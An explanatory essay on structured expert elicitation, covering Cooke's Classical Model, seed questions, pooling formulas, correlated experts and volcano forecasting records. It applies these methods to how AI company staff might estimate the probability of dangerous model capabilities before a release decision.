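Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences in experts' performance were just noise by shuffling their answers. For a panel of fifteen, they created fifteen imaginary experts by dealing out the real answers to each seed question at random, one to each imaginary expert. If the differences were just noise, the shuffled panels would look like the real ones. But if one person in a real panel is consistently good, shuffling scatters that person's answers among the imaginary experts, and the high score disappears.

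Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels a thousand times. In twenty studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of its shuffled versions, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. They estimate that differences between experts could still be noise in about a fifth of the studies.

Shuffling reproduced the very low scores less well than the very high ones. The evidence that some experts are persistently bad is therefore stronger than the evidence that some are persistently excellent, so a company can be more confident in reducing Carol's weight than in giving Ana nearly all the weight.

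The shuffling test also covers only seed questions that the same people answered in the same study. It can't show whether someone who does well on them will do well on a different kind of question, or will still do well two years later.

The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with twenty experts and sixteen seeds, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of leaving out three seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it varied from zero to 100%. Ben's weight is also sensitive to a single answer. If one of the two answers below his 5th percentile had fallen between his 5th and 50th, his calibration score would have been 0.31 and his weight 54%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but doesn't validate any particular set of weights.

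### Critics and replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first asked in 2008 whether performance weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the pool on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of fourteen studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win nine or more about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same technique on 28 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better, but the difference was no longer significant when they expanded the analysis to 40 studies.

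Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times, so both experts deserve equal weight and the pooled probability is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over all ten tosses, the pool assigns the results about a hundredth of the probability it would with equal weights, (0.32/0.5)^10. Colson and Cooke also found that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from those of the standard software.

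The bias is real, and holding out a fifth of the seeds reduces it. Doing so also shows that the benefit is much smaller on new questions. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, performance weights scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the seeds used to set them, and 1.4 times as high on held-out seeds. They outscored equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. In one study, in San Diego, they did worse than equal weights however many seeds the analysts used to set them. Cooke invented the method and is an author of both validation studies, so it would be helpful if a sceptic repeated them using the data, which are public.

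Ecologists have had more modest results. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the Classical Model to the 58 people who had made forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Only 23 passed the calibration test on the thirteen questions. Across the eight groups, the typical calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with performance weights. Performance weighting narrowed the ranges by about 10% of the full range of answers, but in some groups its best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

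A defender of the method can reply that no individual scored above 0.53, so these groups had few outstanding people to favour. Hemming and colleagues conclude that improvement isn't guaranteed, and that the main benefit of seeds is evidence about which pool to trust, even if that is the equal-weight pool. A company could use seeds this way even if it always gave its employees' answers equal weight. If the equal-weight pool of its staff scored 0.0001 on the seeds, the company would know not to rely on that pool for a release decision.

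### Seed questions for AI researchers

A good seed question requires the same kind of reasoning as the target question. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts are no better at them than other people, and how well experts answer them doesn't predict how well they will do in their own field. According to Hanea and Nane, the best seeds are predictions about the same subject as the target. Known facts about the same subject and predictions about a neighbouring one are acceptable, and known facts about a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

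AI companies are well placed to write seeds because they are constantly producing numbers that few people have seen. Some candidates are:

| Seed question | When the answer is known | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the last internal model score on an unpublished virology test? | Already | Somebody on the panel has seen the result |
| What will the next checkpoint score on a private set of hacking challenges? | Within weeks | People on the panel are training the model and can influence its score |
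| In the uplift trial now running, by how many percentage points will people with the model outperform people without it? | When the trial ends | Few such trials exist |
| What percentage of the AI-written changes to the training code will reviewers reject next week? | Within days | Some reviewers are on the panel |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. An uplift trial randomly gives some participants access to a model and compares how well participants with and without access do a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Of these seed questions, those about uplift trials are the most relevant to a target question about weapons, because the trials measure what people can do with the model's help. If a company has only one or two trials under way, the other seed questions have to come from elsewhere.

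A target that involves both hacking and biology needs seeds from both fields. Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should also have exactly the same format as the targets, since skill at one type of judgement may not transfer to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities were, if anything, worse at judging how two quantities were related.

Secrecy is harder inside a company than in most studies. In a later project by Hemming and colleagues, experts working remotely found the source of the seed answers, and an engineer with access to an internal dashboard could look up the answers in seconds. Questions about future results avoid this problem because nobody has the answers yet. For results that already exist, an outside evaluator could hold the answers, and staff could respond with a facilitator present. Anyone who ran an evaluation should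 skip the seed questions about it. The one or two specialists who help write the seed questions can't join the panel, which is a real loss if only five people at the company understand the subject.

The seeds also need to be independent, since the calibration score assumes they are. Ten benchmark scores from one checkpoint are more like a single seed. If the checkpoint is a little better than an insider expected, all ten scores may land between the insider's 50th and 95th percentiles. Every range contains the true answer, but the calibration score is about 0.001, and the insider loses nearly all their weight because of one moderate misjudgement. It is better to spread the seeds over different models, subjects and kinds of measurement, with no more than two or three from any one training run.

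Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane prefer at least fifteen for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. A company that must make a release decision within days can't wait for fifteen predictions to resolve, so it should ask its staff a few seed questions every month and keep their scores. This would also show whether the same people continue to score well over time.

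### Why yes-or-no questions need more seeds

Many questions about dangerous capabilities are yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the model be able to do this by March?" Scoring experts on such questions takes far more seed questions, because each outcome provides much less information about an expert's accuracy.

Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss half the time, five times as often as they should. An analyst who gives the expert ten seed questions and rejects anyone with four or more misses will detect the problem 83% of the time, and will wrongly reject a calibrated expert only about 1% of the time. Suppose another expert gives a 1% probability to events that happen 5% of the time, which is also a fivefold error. To do about as well by rejecting the expert if six or more events happen, the analyst needs around 160 such events, and no company has that many comparable questions about dangerous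 capabilities.

Adding up Brier scores doesn't solve the problem, because the total can hide poor calibration. Colson and Cooke give the example of someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on each toss. This person scores 0.25 per toss whether the coin lands heads 50 times out of 100 or every time. The Classical Model has a version for yes-or-no events, but few analysts have used it and the standard software doesn't include it. *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) revisits how to score such probabilities.

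Turning the target into a quantity is usually easier. The analyst can ask what the model will score on a test, rather than whether it will pass, and work out the probability of passing, as with the 27.5% above. "Will this capability arrive within six months?" can become "How many months will this capability take to arrive?" Ten or fifteen seed questions in the same format are enough for a rough test of each expert.

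### Benchmark scores and rare capabilities

An insider who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a model can help make a weapon. Benchmark scores often follow trends, and staff see new scores every week, so they get plenty of practice and feedback. A rare capability may depend on a model combining several skills for the first time, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

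The seeds also barely test how well experts judge very small probabilities. With ten seeds, a calibrated expert should expect an average of 0.5 true answers below their 5th percentiles and 0.5 above their 95th. An expert could easily pass this test and still say 0.1% when 2% would be right. Asking how many times a model will succeed doesn't help much either. If a model is expected to complete a dangerous task in none of 50 attempts, an expert's 5th and 50th percentiles will both be zero, but the method requires them to differ. Hemming and colleagues recommend avoiding questions about counts that are often zero.

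Other fields have had to use neighbouring subjects too. When analysts needed estimates of how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, they wrote seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. The equivalent for AI might be to ask how much earlier models helped people with harmless laboratory work, or how much the current model helps with a different dangerous task. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate to adjacent subjects, and Hemming and colleagues want to know how distant a seed question can be before it stops predicting anything.

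If engineers forecast the test score and biologists judge what it implies about making a weapon, each group can have seed questions close to the one it is answering. The engineers' seeds can be about benchmark scores and the biologists' about uplift trials.

### Honest on the seeds, shaded on the target

Seed questions measure how well people judge uncertainty when they are trying to. An insider who worries that a high probability might delay a launch can answer every seed honestly and then understate their probability on the target question, without changing their seed score. They have more reason to misreport the target because it could affect everyone's bonus and may never have a known answer, whereas the seeds have little effect on the company and the analyst will check them. Mixing the questions together helps only a little, because staff will recognise the one about weapons.

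Performance weights can make shading more damaging. Suppose Ana believes there is a 27.5% chance that the model will score above 60 on the biology test, but gives answers that imply 10%. With her weight of 72%, the pooled probability falls from 25% to 13%. With equal weights, it would fall only from 48% to 42%. The method gives the most influence to the expert who did best on the seed questions, so it depends heavily on that expert answering the target question honestly.

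The most common version of the method recalculates the weights for each target, using the information score of each expert's answer to that target. This lets experts count for less on questions where they are unsure, but it also lets them gain influence by sounding sure. If Ben narrowed his range on the target enough to raise his information score from 1.15 to 2.3, and Ana's stayed at 0.55, his weight would rise from 28% to 43%. For insiders, fixing each person's weight from the seeds alone is safer. The analyst should also report the equal-weight answer and the answer without the top-weighted expert, so that an executive can see how much the result depends on one employee.

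## Combining the answers and acting on the result

If five insiders answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, their company needs to combine these into one probability to decide whether to add a safeguard. Common formulas give results from under 5% to almost 20% because they rest on different assumptions about the experts.

### Four ways to pool five answers

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, N:

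p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N.

The arithmetic mean of this panel's five answers is 19.4%. Using the mean makes sense if one of the five understands the situation correctly and nobody can tell which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the right probability is 60%, which contributes 12 of the 19.4 percentage points.

The median is the middle answer, 10%. It would stay the same if the highest answer were 11% or 99% instead of 60%, so it suits a panel whose extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than to reflect something the others missed.

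Another method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the logarithms, and turns the average, L, back into a probability:

L = (1/N) Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

The five log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41. Their average is −2.00, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9%. Averaging log-odds assumes that the experts are judging much the same evidence, and that their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds.

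Averaging log-odds gives the same result whether the company updates on new evidence before or after pooling the answers. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) counts this property among its consistency criteria. Suppose a new test result is three times as likely if the model has the capability as if it doesn't, so everyone should triple their odds. With log-odds averaging, the company gets 28.8% in either order. With the mean of the probabilities, it gets 34% if it updates first and 42% if it pools first.

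The drawback of averaging log-odds is that anyone who is nearly certain has a large influence on the result. If the lowest answer had been 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would fall only from 19.4% to 19.0%, but the log-odds average would fall from 11.9% to 4.5%. A single answer of zero would make the pooled probability zero. Kahn avoided this in experiments by raising any probability below 0.01% to 0.01%, but even that is low enough to dominate a panel of five.

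Extremising pushes the pooled answer away from 50%. The analyst multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d, greater than 1, before converting back:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−dL)).

With d = 1.5, the panel's log-odds go from −2.00 to −3.00, and its probability falls from 11.9% to 4.7%. This adjustment is right for some panels, even though it makes the group sound surer than its members.

### Adding evidence instead of averaging it

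*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin to explain the case for extremising. The coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An expert who has seen no tosses should give a probability of 1/2 that the next one lands heads, and an expert who has seen one toss land heads should give 2/3.

Now suppose two experts have each seen one toss, and both say 2/3. If they watched the same toss, the pooled answer should be 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the pooled answer should be 3/4. Any average of two answers of 2/3 is 2/3, but extremising the average log-odds by a factor of 1.58 gives 3/4.

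Forecasters who work separately often resemble the experts who watched different tosses. Averaging their log-odds and then extremising the result is among the best ways to combine their forecasts, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) cites several studies in which extremising improved the average. But the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, often needed little or no extremising. Forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less.

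Insiders are probably more like the team, because they use the same models, see the same benchmark results and attend the same meetings. If they have completed a procedure such as IDEA, each person's second answer should already reflect what the others know, and extremising would count that evidence again. An engineer who has watched a training run and a biologist who has supervised an uplift trial may have separate evidence until they discuss it.

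There is a further problem with extremising small probabilities. Pushing an answer away from 50% assumes that everyone started at 50%, as the experts did with the coin. Few people start there when asked whether a new model can help make a weapon. Kahn measures evidence from whatever probability the experts shared beforehand. If L₀ is the log-odds of that starting point, the extremised log-odds are

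L₀ + d(L − L₀).

Suppose all five insiders would have said 2% before seeing any results from the new model. Their evidence has raised the average to 11.9%, so extremising by a factor of 1.5 should raise it further, to 26%. The standard formula uses the same answers and factor but starts from 50%, so it gives 4.7%. A company that used it would lower its estimate of the risk even though the evidence had raised it. Anyone who plans to extremise should ask the panel for a probability before showing them the new results.

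### How many experts five colleagues are worth

The extent to which colleagues make the same mistakes can be expressed as a correlation, ρ, between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the experts are equally good and every pair has the same correlation, N experts are worth

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five insiders with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7.

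| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 16 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors is ρ, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, the sixteen people who answered Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 would have been equivalent to fewer than two independent experts, and surveying the whole company would not have raised that number above two. Adding one person with different evidence would help more than adding many colleagues with the same evidence.

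In Kahn's model, the effective number is also the right extremising factor when the experts are calibrated. A factor of 1.5 for five people is correct if the correlation ρ is about 0.58. Overconfident experts need a smaller factor. For example, each expert's log-odds might need to be 0.7 times as far from the starting point as stated. If ρ is 0.6, the factor is then 0.7 × 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or 1.03. The corrections for separate evidence and for overconfidence almost cancel in this case, so the plain log-odds average is about right.

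Nobody will know the correlation between experts exactly, so it helps to know which wrong assumption about it reduces accuracy more. Kahn simulated panels of up to ten experts with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Treating the experts as independent worked perfectly when they were, but this method's scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts grew. A plain average of probabilities did significantly worse than the best methods when the correlation was low, but matched them at 0.5. For close colleagues, then, a plain average loses little accuracy, while assuming independence can make the combined forecast much less accurate.

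Very few experts on older panels had strongly correlated errors, according to research by Wilson and Farrow that Cooke and colleagues cite. That is encouraging, but people who share an office and a set of dashboards may have more correlated errors than those panelists did. Discussion can also increase the correlation. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which seeing other people's predictions made forecasts more alike and could make the crowd less accurate.

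Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, deal with correlation by grouping experts who answer seed questions similarly, because experts may not know what they have in common. They then combine the groups, which limits the influence of any one group. Compared with Cooke's Classical Model, their method produced similar median estimates and better calibration, but wider, less informative ranges.

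A simplified version shows how much grouping can matter. Suppose the insiders who said 2%, 5% and 10% work on the same team and rely on the same evaluation, while the other two work elsewhere. If we first average the team's log-odds, then give the result the same weight as each of the other two answers, the pooled probability rises from 11.9% to 21%. An analyst could also abuse the freedom to choose groups, so the groups should be settled before anyone answers.

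### Pooling ranges without losing the disagreement

When the question is about a quantity, analysts often average the experts' percentiles. Cooke and colleagues call this "a very common and rather severe mistake", and give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the lower and upper ends gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider unlikely.

Suppose the numbers are months until a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. A company that believed the average might have its safeguards ready in month five. The safeguards would be at least four months late if the first expert was right, and about five months early if the second was. The averaged range is also no wider than the experts' own ranges, however far apart those are, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

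Averaging probabilities is the better method. For each possible date, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities that the capability will have arrived by then. The pooled 90% range runs from about 0 to 11 months, with almost no probability in the middle. This looks odd, but it accurately shows the two opinions, and anyone who sees it will want to know why they differ. The method requires a full distribution from each expert, which the analyst can construct from three percentiles, as in the Classical Model.

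Averaging experts' best guesses can also produce large errors. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while pooling their distributions gave medians quite close to 200, both with equal weights and with performance weights. A few very high guesses can substantially raise an average of medians but have much less effect on the median of a pooled distribution.

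### Six estimates of deaths in Kuwait

The weights given to experts can greatly change the combined answer. After the First Gulf War, for example, Harvard researchers used expert elicitation to support Kuwait's reparations claim for health damage. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) lists six experts' best estimates of the number of deaths: 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. A plain average would be 541, or 75 without the highest estimate.

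The researchers pooled the experts' distributions instead:

| Weights | Estimated deaths | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82 | 18 to 400 |
| Performance | 35 | 16 to 54 |

Performance weights cut the estimate by more than half and made the range a tenth as wide. Four of the six best estimates lie outside the narrower range, so anyone who relies on it puts a lot of trust in the seed questions.

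Tuomisto, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *Uncertainty in mortality response to airborne fine particulate matter*, tested six European air-pollution experts on twelve seed questions in connection with the Kuwaiti oil fires. They found that equal weights performed acceptably but not as well as performance weights. The scores for this panel in Cooke and Goossens (2008), *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, show that the advantage came from information, where performance weights scored 0.81 and equal weights 0.54. The difference in calibration was negligible, with performance weights scoring 0.58 and equal weights 0.65. The seed questions therefore favoured a narrower range but gave no reason to think the wide one was wrong.

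Nobody can count the deaths, so we can't tell which estimate was closer. In a compensation claim, estimates of 35 and 82 deaths would lead to different payments. For a safety decision, the upper ends of the ranges, 54 and 400, might matter more.

Neither estimate helped Kuwait, because the United Nations commission that judged its claim rejected this kind of evidence as "not actual data". A court could also reject pooled opinions that a company used to defend a release decision, however carefully the company had weighted them.

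### The insider who said 60%

A lone high estimate may be a mistake or the only informed answer, and no pooling formula can tell which.

Weighting experts equally can be dangerous when probabilities are small, because one indefensibly high answer can dominate the average. If four experts say 0.1% and a fifth says 10%, the mean is 2.1%, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed such estimates in its 1997 guidance on assessing earthquake hazards. In an earlier study, one expert had been certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout the northwestern United States.

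The NRC counts an expert as an outlier only if their interpretation is far from everyone else's and they can't support it with solid data or reasoning. An insider who says 60% and can point to a training run is therefore not an outlier. If the expert can't support the view, the guidance allows their weight to be cut drastically. In a panel of five, someone who admits to being the only one in a hundred specialists with that opinion might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. If the other four shared the remaining weight equally, our panel's mean would fall from 19.4% to 9.8%.

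The reasoning is that the panel stands in for the whole scientific community, so a view held by 1% of the community should get 1% of the weight. Cooke and Goossens call this aim a census and contrast it with weighting experts by performance. A census is a poor model for insiders, because the first person to see a new capability will be alone in their view, and a census would give that view little weight.

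The NRC's guidance on talking to the expert is more useful. It recommends giving the expert every opportunity to defend their position, and asking whether that position is representative rather than correct, which feels less like a personal attack. It also recommends that listeners explain the expert's reasoning back, whether or not they agree with it. The NRC sees no need to reduce anyone's weight if doing so would not change the final answer.

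Hartley and French list fear of being an outlier among the pressures that bias experts, so merely singling someone out can push them to retreat. Anthropic's follow-up did single out the worrying answers. It is fairer to ask every panellist the same things:

1. What did you take the question to mean?
2. What is the most important evidence for your answer, and who else has seen it?
3. What result would make you halve your odds, and what result would make you double them?
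4. What is your answer as "1 in X"?

This treats the low answers as just as open to error as the high ones, which is reasonable because the 2% is almost as far from the panel's average as the 60% is on the log-odds scale. When a client asks who gave the crazy numbers, Cooke and Goossens advise replying that the client can find out but doesn't need to, and that knowing won't make things easier. Inside a company, where the client may be the expert's boss, it is better not to offer to reveal the name. If anyone changes an answer, the analyst should record both versions and the reason. The analyst should drop an answer only if the person who gave it agrees that it was a mistake or concerned a different question.

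The disagreement often depends on a fact that someone can check. Suppose the insider who said 60% saw a model complete a dangerous task during training, and the other four, who average 9.25%, suspect that the test was faulty. If there is a 30% chance that the result was genuine, and everyone would accept 60% if it was and 9.25% if it wasn't, the pooled probability is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 9.25%, or 24.5%. Rerunning the test would show whether to use 60% or 9.25%.

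### When to add a safeguard

The simplest rule for acting on a probability compares two costs. Let C be the cost of a safeguard, and let V be the average loss it would prevent if the model has the dangerous capability. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pV. With it, the company pays C for certain. Adding the safeguard is cheaper if pV > C, so the company should add it when

p > C/V.

V has to allow for the possibility that nobody misuses the capability and that the safeguard fails. If a catastrophe would cost $20 billion, has a 1% chance of happening if the model has the capability, and would be half as likely with the safeguard, V is $20 billion × 0.01 × 0.5, or $100 million. Applied to the panel, this gives:

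| Cost of the safeguard | Add it if the probability exceeds | Pooling methods that favour adding it |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 3% | All four |
| $8 million | 8% | Mean (19.4%), log-odds average (11.9%), median (10%) |
| $15 million | 15% | Mean only |
| $30 million | 30% | None |

The company doesn't need to choose a formula to decide on the cheapest and most expensive safeguards. For those in between, the mean is a reasonable default for combining insiders' answers. If each of the five insiders is equally likely to be right, the expected loss without a safeguard is the average of the losses their answers imply, which is the mean probability times V. The mean also reflects how high the 60% answer was, which the median would ignore. However, one careless answer can move the mean of five answers by many percentage points, so the company should investigate surprising answers before combining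 them.

The loss is often harder to estimate than the probability. If the catastrophe would cost $200 billion instead of $100 million, the threshold for adding the $15 million safeguard falls from 15% to 0.0075%, and the safeguard is worth adding under every pooling method. The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the original $100 million loss, its threshold would be 150%, so it would never add the safeguard.

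The rule assumes that the company has to decide now. If it can rerun the disputed test before release, waiting may be better than either choice. At 24.5%, the company should add the $15 million safeguard. If it reruns the test first, there is a 30% chance that it will need the safeguard and a 70% chance that it can release without it, at an expected loss of $9.25 million. The average cost is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 9.25, or about $11 million, so the rerun is worth up to about $4 million if it settles the question.

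### Publishing the spread

A panel that answered 18%, 19%, 19%, 20% and 21% would also have a mean of 19.4%, and the cost-loss rule would give the same decision. But that panel has no obvious dispute to investigate, while someone on the real panel may have seen something the others haven't. A reader who knows only the pooled number can't tell which panel produced it.

The individual answers are also useful to people who weigh the consequences differently. A regulator who counts harm to the public may have a threshold of 2% where the company's is 15%, and may prefer another pooling method. With all five answers, the regulator can redo the calculation. New Zealand's volcanologists similarly report an upper range along with their estimates.

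The spread of the answers is not a margin of error. If they range from 2% to 60%, the right probability could still lie outside that range, and five colleagues who all say 1% after reading the same flawed evaluation could all be wrong. When the company publishes the answers, it should therefore also say what evidence the panellists had in common.

Cooke and Goossens recommend that a group agree on its method before anyone knows the result. Anyone who then rejects the result has to show what was wrong with the method. Before the panel meets for a release decision, the company would write down the pooling formula, the value of C/V and the rule for dropping answers. It could still override the result, but it would have to explain why.

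## How elicited probabilities have performed at volcanoes

Volcanologists' record is one of the best available tests of the methods described so far. They have used formal elicitation since the 1990s, and they usually find out whether their forecasts came true. The same specialists make repeated forecasts for the same volcano as it changes, sometimes covering the next year and sometimes only the next day, and people may die if they get it wrong.

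Volcanologists turned to formal methods after a dispute over La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe that began to shake and vent steam in 1976. A group of scientists led by Haroun Tazieff judged that no major eruption was coming. Others feared one that would endanger over 70,000 people, and the authorities ordered a three-month evacuation that cost several hundred million dollars. No major eruption came. Sparks and Aspinall argue in *Volcanic Activity* that the cautious scientists nevertheless better understood how little anyone knew.

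The public quarrel damaged volcanologists' credibility. Aspinall (2006) recalls in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that the quarrel led to a 1994 proposal to use Cooke's Classical Model in future crises, the next of which began a year later.

### Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat started erupting in July 1995, after about 400 quiet years. In June 1997, an avalanche of hot gas and rock killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. That December, a panel of scientists made the first comprehensive assessment of the risk to islanders. The panel and the committee that replaced it in 2003 kept updating the assessment, later about every six months. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the scientists kept the same method throughout so that people could compare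 the assessments.

The hazard kept changing. In *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, Wadge, Voight and colleagues list five phases of lava extrusion between 1995 and 2010, separated by pauses of nine months to about two years.

At a typical meeting, the experts considered monitoring data, computer models and the histories of similar volcanoes, then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 events over the next year, such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome. The analysts pooled these probabilities with the Classical Model and used the results to simulate how many people might die. For example, the pooled probability that the next significant development, within a year, would be a return of lava extrusion was 34%, with a credible interval of 6% to 66%. Every forecast expired at the next significant event, because the conditions the experts had assumed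 no longer held.

Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of these forecasts using the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast)/(Brier score of a reference forecast).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that does worse than the reference scores below 0. The reference was an "uninformed" forecast, such as one based only on how often the event happens. Aspinall's lecture slides provide the counts:

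| Forecasts | Number | Beat the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 | 81% |
| Other | 35 | 23 | 66% |
| All | 110 | 84 | 76% |

(The published account gives 83% for the life-critical forecasts, as do the slides, but 61 out of 75 is 81%.)

This is a good record, but counting wins can make a panel that understates risks look better than it is. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, and the reference forecast is 20%. A panel that always says 10%, half the true risk, will beat the reference in the 80% of years without the event. But its average Brier score will be 0.17, worse than the reference's 0.16. The average skill score would reveal this, but Aspinall and Wadge report only how often the panel won.

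The Montserrat experts probably erred in the other direction, giving too high a probability to disasters that didn't happen. Aspinall notes that the fourteen life-critical failures include some important life-threatening scenarios, and attributes this to caution. Aspinall and Wadge also say that no hazard had surprised the scientists or been larger than the scenarios they had considered.

However, the 110 forecasts provide less evidence than 110 independent tests would. If the volcano is quiet for a year, low probabilities for an explosion, a collapse and a sideways blast all score well.

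The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the published account. Aspinall and Wadge credit measures informed by the risk assessments, and point to several later flows that could easily have caused deaths if the authorities had not updated the access restrictions. But the population had fallen from about 12,000 to just over 4,000, and Aspinall and Wadge could link few if any individual decisions directly to the committee's advice. The safety record is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the probabilities were.

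### How 28 participants scored at Piton de la Fournaise

The Montserrat scorecard rates pooled forecasts, which can be good even if many individual experts are poorly calibrated. An exercise in April 2021 shows how much individuals can differ. For *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios*, Tadini, Harris and colleagues asked 28 people about an imaginary eruption of Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of La Réunion. Most were scientists, including five PhD students, but the group also included three civil protection officers and a retired journalist who had covered the volcano for over thirty years.

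The group met by video call and spent 45 minutes answering sixteen seed questions, mostly about the island and its past eruptions, without looking anything up. They then received four bulletins about the imaginary crisis and had twenty minutes to answer three questions on each.

Twenty of the 28 participants had calibration scores below 0.01, well under the usual pass mark of 0.05. Poor scores are common in other fields too. The conditions were harsh, though, and only nine participants had taken part in an elicitation before.

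The standard method of choosing a cut-off would have given all the weight to two people. Tadini and colleagues instead used a looser cut-off of 0.01, which spread the weight over eight people, with shares from 2% to 30%. They also dropped a seed question whose answers were widely scattered. Both choices are defensible, but they made them after seeing the answers.

Professional background was a poor guide to performance. Two of the four non-scientists received weight, compared with six of the 24 scientists, and those two non-scientists together held about 45% of the total weight. With such small numbers this could be chance, but it would be hard to justify giving the scientists more weight because of their job titles.

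The two groups also interpreted the same bulletin very differently. When Tadini and colleagues asked for the probability that an eruption would begin within six hours, the scientists' weighted answers peaked at about 90% and the others' at about 20%. The pooled median was 41%, with a 90% range of 6% to 90%. The eruption was imaginary, so neither group's answers can be checked against an outcome.

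The scenario was deliberately unfamiliar. The imaginary vent opened near a town, outside the volcano's uninhabited caldera. Since the island's observatory opened in 1979, 81 eruptions had occurred inside the caldera and only two outside it. When a bulletin placed the tremor beyond the edge of the observatory's standard map, one expert asked whether the map was wrong. Tadini and colleagues suspect that long experience of routine eruptions influenced the local experts' judgements. AI insiders who have watched ten models improve gradually could have similar trouble judging an eleventh that improves in a new way.

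Before the exercise, participants also said how certain they would need to be to answer "no" if asked whether a volcano would erupt by tomorrow. Most wanted to be at least 80% certain. An official who hears "no" from such an expert could therefore face a risk of almost 20%.

### Whakaari before the eruption

Whakaari, or White Island, is about 50 km off the coast of New Zealand's North Island and used to be a popular tourist destination. According to GeoNet (2019), the country's hazard-monitoring service, the monitoring team had estimated the probability of an eruption there since early 2013 as part of safety procedures for its own staff.

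The team keeps judgements about the present separate from forecasts. The scientists first agree, usually by voting, on an alert level that describes what the volcano is doing now. Each scientist then independently estimates the probability of an eruption within a set period, and everyone's estimate counts equally.

On 18 November 2019, the team raised the alert level from 1 to 2, the highest level for a volcano that isn't erupting. On 2 December, it estimated an 8–14% chance of an eruption affecting the area beyond the vent in the next four weeks. The volcano erupted on 9 December, while tourists and guides were on the island, and 22 people died.

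The 8–14% range runs from the 50th to the 84th percentile of the scientists' individual estimates, so about half the team thought the chance was 8% or less and about one in six thought it was above 14%. (On a bell curve, the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the mean.) The range is not a margin of error or a 90% credible interval. For the five insiders who answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the same method would give about 10–34%.

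Scientists who fear for people's lives may be tempted to raise their estimates. Reporting the upper half of the answers lets the higher figure reflect this caution while the median stays realistic, but readers don't see the lower, more reassuring half.

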